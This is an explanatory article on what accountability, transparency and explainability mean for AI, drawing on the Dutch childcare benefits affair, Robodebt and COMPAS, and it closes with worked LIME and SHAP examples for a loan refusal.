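# Accountable, transparent and explainable AI as a remedy for AI's social and environmental harms

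## What do accountable, transparent and explainable mean when said of AI?

Governments, researchers and campaigners ask for accountability, transparency and explainability when artificial intelligence (AI) systems threaten people or the environment. The threats include accidents, wrongful or biased decisions about credit, work and welfare, the electricity and water that large computing sites consume, and the carbon emitted to power them. Transparency means that people outside the organisation that runs an AI system can get information about the system, how it was made, how it is used and what effects it has. Explainability is how far a person can get an understandable and accurate account of why a system produced an output. Accountability is a relation in which an actor, such as a company, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, that can question it, judge it and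 impose consequences.

Accountability, transparency and explainability can each exist without the other two, though many writers treat the terms as near-synonyms. A remedy that supplies the wrong one may not reduce the harm.

### How a model comes to refuse a loan

Most current AI systems use machine learning. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable internal numbers, and training means setting those numbers from data. To build a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, engineers collect records of past loans and their outcomes. A training program runs each record through the model, compares the prediction with what the borrower did, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the predictions stop improving, and the engineers keep the numbers fixed from then on. Using the trained model, for instance on a new applicant, is called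 inference. Nobody writes down a rule for who should get a loan, so any rule the model follows is contained in its numbers. A simple credit scorecard may have twenty of them. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses, and they can have many billions.

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A bank employee enters her income, debts and years in her present job into a model, which returns a score below the bank's cut-off, and the bank sends her a letter of refusal. The bank licenses the model from a vendor, which trained it on the repayment records of other lenders' customers, and runs it in a data centre rented from another company.

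Here, the vendor is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the model. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on customers, citizens, patients or staff. The applicant is an affected person, someone who is subject to a decision that an AI system helps make or who bears the system's side effects. The people who live beside the data centre and share its water supply are also affected persons, even though they have not applied to the bank for anything.

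The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, divides the roles in a similar way. In the European Commission's text, *Article 3* defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A bank that commissioned a model and ran it under its own name would therefore be a provider even if it wrote none of the code. According to Yesiltuna (2026), the term "deployer" had appeared in EU law only once before the Act, in a non-binding recital on payment services. An earlier draft of the Act used "user" instead, which could as easily suggest the bank's customer as the bank.

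### Accountability: an actor and a forum

Scholars have used "accountability" very loosely. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Most recent work on AI uses a narrower definition from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a way to establish whether European officials answered to anybody, and thought the word was too broad for this purpose if it also covered fairness, efficiency and good intentions. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and divided the giving of an account into stages.

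The actor must first inform the forum about its conduct and give reasons if something has gone wrong. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It then passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If the forum for the refused loan is a financial ombudsman, the bank must hand over its lending criteria, the applicant's score and its grounds for relying on the vendor's model. The ombudsman can ask why the cut-off is set where it is and whether anyone checked the debts, and can then find that the bank treated the applicant unfairly. The bank may have to reopen the application or pay her compensation.

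Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He still prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but do obtain redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and is blunter: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." His model case is the Magna Carta of 1215. Clause 61 let any four of twenty-five elected barons bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, and let the twenty-five back the claim with force.

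Punishment may be the consequence that matters least to the loan applicant. Cranefield and Oren relay a list of remedies from work on public services that also includes correcting the error, compensating the person and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. The applicant needs recourse, a way to obtain a review, a changed decision or compensation. She also needs a standard to judge the bank by, because an ombudsman with no rule about fair lending could question the bank at length and have no basis for a finding. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, therefore adds standards to the list of necessary elements, alongside the actor, the forum, the process and the implications.

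"Accountable AI" is a slightly misleading phrase on this account. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Norm* that AI systems lack the legal personhood to be the real actor in an accountability relation, and they treat a model only as a stand-in for auditing. Cranefield and Oren go further and ask how software agents could give accounts to one another. That may prove useful inside complex systems, but software has no money to compensate a borrower and no licence to lose. Where people may be harmed, the accountable party has to be a person or an organisation, though it can be difficult to work out which one.

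### Transparency: information about what, to whom and when

Transparency means providing information, but the term is vague until someone specifies what information is provided, to whom and when. The vendor of a credit-scoring model might describe its training data to a bank before a sale, report error rates to a regulator once a year, or publish its electricity use. Even with all three disclosures, the bank could refuse a loan applicant without telling her at the time that a model had scored her.

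In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) define a system as transparent only to someone in a particular role, to the degree that its structure can settle the questions that role entitles or obliges the person to ask. They developed the idea using an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. A rejected candidate who asks "why?" is asking about a whole process, including selection criteria, competitors and human decisions, so a figure for the model's accuracy does not answer the question. The same holds for the loan. The vendor knows what went into training, the bank knows how it set the cut-off, and the data-centre company reads the electricity and water meters. Answering the applicant's question takes both the vendor's knowledge and the bank's. A neighbour of the data centre who wants to know how much water the bank's lending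 model accounts for would have to combine the meter readings with a record of how much of the site's computing the bank used.

Brännström and colleagues leave aside whether the applicant would understand the answer because, they argue, a true answer has to exist before anyone can present it well. That order of work is sensible, but a system can pass their test and still give an answer that baffles the applicant.

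Outsiders get information mainly through disclosure and audit. Disclosure means publishing or handing over specified information, by choice or by legal duty. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against a stated standard, carried out by its own staff or by outsiders. Either can contribute to an accountability relation. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's model to algorithmic systems, treats any record as potential support for accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. But Bovens notes that transparency "is not enough" for accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. For example, the bank could publish two hundred pages on its model without anyone having a duty to read them.

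### Explainability and the sources of opacity

An explanation has to concern a particular output, make sense to the person who receives it, and be accurate. The last two requirements can conflict, because an explanation simple enough for that person to understand may leave out most of what the model computed. Researchers call how closely an explanation matches what produced the output its faithfulness. Faithfulness is mainly a concern for post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the output by a separate method or by the model itself.

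How hard it is to get an explanation depends on why the system is opaque. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The most familiar is deliberate secrecy, where the vendor hides its model from competitors and from applicants who might game it. Transparency directly addresses secrecy, because the information exists and its owner could release it.

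Lack of technical skill is a different obstacle. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it is not enough to help them understand a system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats opacity as relative to the observer: a model may be a "glass box" to its developers but opaque to a loan officer. Explainability partly addresses this by giving reasons in plain language. An accountability forum, such as a court or regulator, can also help because it can hire the expertise that an applicant lacks.

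Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and character of the model. Training fits the model's internal numbers to the data without requiring the result to resemble human reasoning, so an engineer who can print out every number may still be unable to say why this applicant scored low. Disclosure does not solve this problem, but explainability would, either through a method that extracts reasons from a complex model or through the choice of a simpler one. Where neither is available, accountability can still settle who bears the consequences of not knowing, for instance if a regulator forbids the bank to rely on a score it cannot justify.

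People call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but its workings are secret or impossible to follow. The phrase covers both a secret scorecard and a published model that nobody understands, and these need different remedies.

### Three versions of the same refusal

A system can be transparent without being explainable. Suppose that the vendor in the loan example publishes the code, the model's internal numbers, a description of the training data, the error rates for men and for women, and the amount of electricity used in training. Outside researchers could learn a good deal from this, including whether the model makes mistakes more often about women. But when the applicant asks why she scored 540 when the cut-off was 600, she gets no answer, because the score came from millions of arithmetical steps that nobody can turn into reasons without distorting them.

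Suppose the vendor replaces the model with a twenty-line scorecard. She learns from the letter that her recorded debts lowered her score by 80 points. That explanation is accurate, but the debts belong to another woman of the same name. Bank staff refer her to the vendor, and the vendor replies that lending decisions are up to the bank. If no ombudsman, court or regulator can make either company respond, nobody is accountable, and she has a faithful explanation of a wrong decision but no way to change it.

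The bank can be accountable even while its system is opaque. This would be the case if it used the original model, still secret and unexplained, but a regulator had the power to examine refusals. The bank could not say how the model arrived at 540, but it could say why it chose the model, what tests it ran and why nobody checked the debts. If those answers were poor, the regulator could fine the bank or order a fresh decision by a human. The regulator is the forum here, and it judges the bank's conduct, which includes buying the model and relying on it.

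*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument that doctors cannot be fully accountable for decisions they make with a black-box system, because accountability requires control over the decision and awareness of its consequences. This seems right for a doctor or loan officer who had no say in the choice of tool, but the argument is much weaker for a bank that could have bought a different one. Even if the bank is accountable, a regulator who sees only scores and outcomes may miss an unlawful reason for refusing a loan, which an explanation would have exposed. Bagave and colleagues regard explainability as a tool for accountability, not a solution on its own.

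### Official and research usage

Official documents do not keep to these distinctions. For the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, transparency starts with telling people that AI is in use. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* does not generally extend transparency to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, holds, however, that a serious threat to human rights may call for sharing code or data. The OECD defines explainability by its purpose, which is to let people understand and challenge an outcome. It also warns that requiring explainability can lower accuracy if developers have to reduce a problem to a few variables that humans can follow.

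The gap is widest over accountability. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* defines it as an expectation that organisations will make sure their AI systems function properly and will demonstrate this, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits. The definition doesn't include a forum, meaning someone to whom the organisation must answer. The OECD uses a separate word, "liability", for adverse legal implications. A bank that keeps excellent records could satisfy the principle even if an applicant it refused had nobody to complain to.

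EU usage treats explainability as part of transparency. The AI Act's Recital 27 describes transparent systems as ones that allow "appropriate traceability and explainability" and make people aware they are dealing with AI. Guidance from the EU-funded project PANELFIT also applies explainability to human decisions, such as where to use a system. The recital lists accountability among seven principles but describes only the other six. In the 2019 ethics guidelines behind the recital, accountability includes auditability, minimising and reporting negative impacts, openness about trade-offs, and redress, according to Bagave and colleagues. None of the three terms is among the 68 definitions in the Act's original Article 3.

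The articles also differ in who must receive the information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, developers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions covering accuracy, known risks and the computing hardware required, but the list omits electricity and water. In the loan story, the bank receives those instructions, and the applicant's own rights must come from elsewhere. Credit assessment counts as high-risk, but the legal-news service Mondaq reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 50 requires a different kind of transparency, which the Commission describes as making sure that people know they are talking to a chatbot and that software can detect AI-generated material. Under the Commission's guidelines, those duties start on 2 August 2026.

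Researchers disagree about whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean different things. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper that draws on work with Canadian industry, ties interpretability to how a model functions internally and explainability to why it made a particular decision. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants likewise took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, whatever the output, and saw explainability as the broader term. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds that some authors insist on the distinction while others use the words interchangeably. A bank that asks its vendor for an interpretable model may therefore expect a scorecard that its staff can read line by line, but receive a black box with an explanation tool.

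## Why are they expected to reduce harm?

Most people who ask for accountable, transparent and explainable AI expect it to change what developers and deployers do. They reason that once someone releases information about a system, a person able to act on it will understand it and find a fault, a body with power will penalise the organisation for it, and the organisation will then change its conduct. A separate argument is that people deserve reasons from those who have power over them, even where giving reasons prevents no harm.

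### From information to changed conduct

Transparency can reduce harm only if the information is released in time and concerns the cause of the harm. A bank that lends unfairly has little reason to volunteer evidence of it, so disclosure usually depends on a legal duty, a leak or a persistent outsider. Someone in a position to act must then receive the information and be able to understand it. A refused loan applicant could complain, but her own refusal is not enough to reveal a pattern. Finding one might take a researcher with records of ten thousand refusals, who has no power to reopen an application.

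Finding a fault requires both data and a standard, such as a fair-lending law. A regulator, court, parliament or large group of customers must then be willing to act, and the consequences they impose must outweigh what the organisation gains by carrying on. Those consequences must also reach the people who can change the system, and those people must change the harmful part. A bank embarrassed by its published error rates could stop publishing them instead of reducing them.

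If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nobody knows the real odds, and the steps are probably not independent, since a scandal that emboldens a regulator also attracts journalists. Still, a law that strengthens only one step may achieve little, because the other steps can still fail. The chain can also prevent harm in advance, because a bank that expects awkward questions may test its model before launch. This may be the chain's most valuable effect, but it leaves little evidence.

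### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands reimburses part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax office pays in advance and settles up later, so parents can end up owing money. In 2013 it began to score applications with a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses official documents to reconstruct how the model worked. Its makers compared past applications that the office had classed as correct with those it had classed as incorrect. The model then scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The office automatically approved low-scoring applications. It sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who was given no reasons for the score, and suspended payment.

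A missing signature could be enough for the tax office to reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the office presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused repayment by instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. They did not know that a model had selected them, so they could not challenge it.

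Four public advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble, and in August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. Some of the tax office's own staff also objected, including the lawyer Sandra Palmen, who is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. But the affair became a national scandal only in 2018, after two MPs, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a lawyer for the parents, Eva González Pérez, had pressed for documents.

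The discrimination took longer to establish. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began its inquiry after a tip in April 2017 and adopted its findings in July 2020, according to its decision *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The authority found that the model had used the citizenship indicator unlawfully from March 2016 to October 2018. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021. It imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, in April 2022 for a blacklist of 270,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Fining a finance ministry mostly transfers money within the government, so the resignation and the compensation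 bill were more serious consequences.

That bill is approaching €12 billion. About 70,000 people have come forward and the state has recognised 44,000 as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Payment is slow. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of the claims for extra compensation was settling about 300 a month in September 2026, and that State Secretary Palmen said it needed to settle at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. Courts are still extending the state's liability. Parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, cite a judgment published on 25 November 2026 that makes the state liable for harm to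 a victim's children.

Amnesty International argues that a more open tax office would have brought the harm to light sooner. This is very plausible for the discrimination, since any outside reviewer with the list of risk factors would have noticed a yes-or-no field for citizenship. The argument is less convincing for the ruinous repayments, which were visible in court files for years. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law behind them until October 2019. The main failure there was that a court with the power to stop the practice saw it and allowed it to continue.

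Some conduct did change. The tax office dropped the citizenship indicator in October 2018, almost two years before the authority's findings. The scandal also affected organisations that had no part in it. *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, cites internal emails in which officials phased out a separate welfare-fraud scorecard because of how it would look after the benefits affair. Secrecy has changed less. In October 2026 an independent inquiry was examining why the finance ministry had not shared a store of sensitive documents with a parliamentary inquiry.

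### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, and anyone could have followed its central calculation. Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2016 the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported. If a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits, the averaging would assign him A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he earned nothing. He would appear to have hidden income throughout his time on benefits. The government left people in his position to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

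The method was simple, but the letters did not explain it clearly, and the government did not disclose its legal weakness. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that such averaging did not comply with the law. Recipients began to compare their letters online in late 2016 under the hashtag #NotMyDebt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, other recipients could not learn of the decision and rely on it. The scheme ran for more than two more years and ended after legal-aid lawyers took individual cases to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that one woman's debt was unlawful.

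The judge who approved the later class-action settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Publishing a tribunal ruling in 2017 might have spared many people, and it would not have required any advance in explaining algorithms.

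### COMPAS: an argument that disclosure started

Judges and probation officers in parts of the United States use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained the scores through a public-records request and matched them with arrests over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

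The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair because a given rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the black defendants rated higher risk reoffended, against 59% of the white defendants. Both sides' figures were correct, but they were using different measures of fairness. ProPublica's complaint corresponds to what *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) lists as equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. Northpointe defended predictive parity, which requires a high score to be equally reliable for each group.

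The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why a tool cannot usually satisfy both. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

When two groups reoffend at different rates, a prediction tool with the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and false negative rate (the share of reoffenders it misses) for both must have different false positive rates (the share of non-reoffenders it flags). For example, suppose 60 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 30 of 100 in another. In each group, the tool catches two-thirds of the reoffenders, and two-thirds of the people it flags reoffend. It then flags 60 people in the first group, including 20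 of the 40 who do not reoffend, for a false positive rate of 50%. In the second group it flags 30 people, including 10 of the 70 who do not reoffend, for a rate of 14%. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

The records request therefore let outsiders check a secret tool without seeing its formula. They could not settle which error matters more, because that is a choice about how to distribute mistakes among people, and no legislature had made it. The data were also limited because "reoffend" meant a new arrest, so the figures partly reflect where the police patrol.

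### Costs that neighbours and buyers cannot see

The environmental argument begins with prices. A company that runs a chatbot pays for electricity and water, but the price may leave out the carbon emitted, the strain on the local grid or the depletion of a scarce water source. Economists call such costs externalities because they fall on people outside the transaction. A customer comparing two chatbots can see what each one charges but not which one emits less. A town council considering a new data centre cannot bargain over water use that the operator has not declared.

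Friends of the Earth's *Harnessing AI for environmental justice*, a paper for campaigners, says that the whole-life impact of generative models is extremely hard to establish, largely because big technology companies withhold the data. It adds that these companies do not have to disclose the mix of energy sources that powers their data centres, though it says EU law has brought some progress on reporting. The hope is that published figures would let buyers switch suppliers, residents object and regulators set limits.

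The chain is harder to complete for environmental harms than in a welfare case. A parent who loses a benefit knows she has lost it, but a household near a data centre may notice only a higher bill or a lower river, either of which could have several causes. Carbon emissions do damage worldwide, so no single community has a claim that matches the harm. Even when the facts are known, some of those affected have nobody to complain to. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* notes that electronic waste from discarded chips and servers can leak lead and mercury into soil and water, and that nearby communities often lack legal protection or any recourse.

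Disclosure alone also doesn't change prices. A carbon tax or water charge works even on customers who don't read sustainability reports, and power stations in the EU already pay for their emissions. But a government needs measurements before it can charge for water or ration grid connections, so the case for environmental disclosure is strongest where someone will use the figures to set a price or a limit.

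### Reasons as something people deserve

Some philosophers think that a model wrongs a person if it decides her prospects without telling her anything, even if it is perfectly accurate and regardless of the total harm. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People cannot easily leave institutions such as schools, employers and welfare offices. To look after their interests there, they must know the rules well enough to plan, and be able to spot and contest mistakes afterwards. Even if a refusal was correct, an applicant who knows that her debts counted against her can pay them down before she applies again.

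Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) argues that explanations are owed to the public as well as to the people directly affected. Lazar argues that those who govern others through computational systems exercise power, which is justified only if the right people hold it and use it by proper procedures. Members of a political community can judge whether these conditions are met only if they know enough about how the system works and who controls it. On this view, the Dutch tax office owed the public an explanation as well as each parent, and a letter listing one family's risk factors would not have been enough. Vredenburgh's account requires giving an applicant reasons for her own case, whereas Lazar's requires giving citizens an explanation of the whole system.

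The Dutch government later treated stopping a benefit without a prior letter as bias in itself, because the parent had no chance to respond, and paid at least €30,000 to people who qualified on that ground. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents were not victims. Many had received letters, but state secretaries stopped officials from checking the records. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, and said that it could not draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file.

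### Are human deciders any less opaque?

Critics reply that requiring explanations holds machines to a higher standard than people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody yet fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. Medicine relies on trials to show what works, partly because plausible theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. London argues that if a diagnostic model has proved accurate in careful tests, doctors should not reject it for a less accurate one that they can understand.

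*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that demanding a full account of a model's inner workings applies a double standard, because we don't demand this of people who make public decisions. A judge gives reasons in terms of facts and rules, and nobody expects her to explain how her brain reached the decision. Her stated reasons may also be wrong about what moved her. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice.

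The Dutch affair lends them some support. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the tax office investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. It used ordinary database searches that staff chose to run, so the prejudice would have remained without the model.

Many systems, however, don't meet the condition of proven accuracy. Ferrara points out that a model can be highly accurate on average and still discriminate against a subgroup, for example by refusing loans to creditworthy applicants from a minority. Some deployers also can't measure accuracy reliably. Researchers running a drug trial can count who recovers, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The Dutch model learned from files that officials had already classed as incorrect, so a high accuracy score would have shown mainly that its outputs matched those officials'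 judgments. Dressel and Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as untrained volunteers who read a short description of each defendant.

A harsh official affects one caseload, and a claimant may get a different official on appeal, but a faulty model repeats its error for every claimant with the same features. The comparison with judges also supports a duty to explain decisions, because judges must publish reasons that a higher court can test. Neither the Dutch parents nor the Australian welfare recipients received such reasons.

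The double-standard objection is a sound reason to reject the demand that every decision come with a faithful account of the model's internal computation, but it does not justify secrecy. London's position depends on someone running the tests and showing the results to people who can challenge them, which requires disclosure and audit.

### How the demands became standard principles

Computer scientists held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in 2014, and the COMPAS dispute brought the subject to a much wider public in 2016. Companies, governments and professional bodies then quickly published ethics guidelines. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 such documents, most of them issued after 2016. Transparency, a category that included explainability, was the most common theme and appeared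 in 73. Responsibility and accountability appeared in 60. Sustainability appeared in only 14, so environmental harm was a minor concern when these terms were becoming established.

Governments adopted the same terms. The OECD's members and six other countries endorsed its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 drew on them a month later. The OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability in 2024. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, with a chapter on the environment. Neither text is legally binding, so a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue a government or a company for breaching it.

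## How can a model's decision be explained?

International principles call for explainable AI but do not prescribe a method. A developer can build a model simple enough for people to read, or keep a complex one and add post-hoc explanations of its outputs. The choice depends partly on who the explanation is for. A refused loan applicant may want to know what to change, while an analyst at the bank may want to check whether the model has learned something absurd. A company testing a chatbot may want to know why the chatbot deleted a file.

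### Models simple enough to read

Suppose the bank in the loan example uses a scorecard, which adds and subtracts points. Everyone starts at 440, gains 4 points for each £1,000 of yearly income and 10 for each year in their present job, and loses 10 for each £1,000 of debt. The applicant earns £30,000, has held her job for six years and, according to the bank's records, owes £8,000. Her score is 440 + 120 + 60 − 80 = 540, below the cut-off of 600. She can work out by hand that she would have scored 620 without the debts, so if they belong to someone else, she knows to dispute them.

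The points come from data. A statistician usually fits a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a weighted sum of the inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of repayment, each x is an input such as income, and each b is a weight learned during training. The statistician then rescales and rounds the weights into convenient points. If the bank picks a scale on which every 40 points doubles the odds of repayment, losing 80 points for debts means this applicant's estimated odds are a quarter of those of an otherwise identical person who owes nothing.

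A rule list is a short series of if-then statements that are checked in order. A bank might use this one for loan applications: if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse; otherwise, if her debts exceed half her income, refuse; otherwise, approve. The first rule that applies decides the case, so a clerk can explain a refusal by pointing to that rule. An expert can write the list, or a program can use past records to find a short list that predicts well.

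In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use only such models. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, while one that did not would sometimes mislead. Rudin also holds that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as income and debt. Her argument is strong for lending, where a bank can test a scorecard against the black box before buying either. It is weaker for photographs, speech and free text, because a short scorecard cannot produce a diagnosis from a million pixels.

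A model with a simple form can still be hard to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can be expected to understand a weighted sum in which hundreds or thousands of inputs matter, even if they can see every weight. The weights can also mislead when inputs overlap. If a scorecard includes both income and tax paid, training may give income too many points and compensate by subtracting points for tax. An applicant reading the scorecard would then think that paying tax counts against her.

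### Fitting a simple model around one decision

If a bank already uses a black-box model, an analyst can still examine how it behaves for applicants similar to this one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for this purpose. It relies on the fact that a complicated function can be close to a straight line over a short distance. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model the analyst can query.

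The analyst first describes the case in pieces that a person can understand, such as the words in an email, the patches of a photograph, or the income and debts on a loan form. A program makes thousands of altered copies with some pieces removed or replaced, and runs the model on each. It counts the copies most like the original most heavily and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

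Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where z runs over the altered copies, f(z) is the black box's output for a copy, π(z) is how heavily the copy counts, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used the penalty to cap the number of pieces in an explanation. They set π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ controls how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance.

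Suppose the vendor's black box uses only income and debts, and gives this applicant a 0.10 probability of approval. The probability rises to 0.40 when the program swaps her debts for typical ones, to 0.35 when it swaps her income instead, and to 0.50 when it swaps both. If each swap halves a copy's weight in the fit, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.567 and subtracts 0.20 for her income and 0.25 for her debts. An analyst would report that both counted against her, the debts slightly more.

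The sum comes to 0.117 rather than 0.10, because low income and high debts do more damage together than a simple sum can represent. The figures also depend on a setting that the analyst chose. If each swap cut a copy's weight to a quarter, the contributions would be −0.22 and −0.27. Random sampling adds further variation in real cases, where the program tries only some of the possible copies, as Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) showed in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*

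LIME is most obviously useful to people deciding whether to use a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection and would probably have failed on posts from elsewhere, but its test accuracy gave no sign of this.

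In 2016, explaining one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes. The method cannot explain some behaviour, however long it runs. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches of the picture cannot reveal the reason, because no single patch is responsible.

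### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

LIME is a form of feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs that went into it. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form, a starting value plus one contribution per input. They proposed to calculate the contributions with a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out the rule in 1953 to split a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. Each member's share is the average change in the winnings when that member joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

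In Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the inputs take the place of the team members and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

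In the loan example, the average approval probability is 0.50. It falls to 0.40 when only the applicant's income is known, to 0.35 when only her debts are known, and to 0.10 when both are known. Either income or debts can be added first.

| Order | Change when income joins | Change when debt joins |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
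| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.175 | −0.225 |

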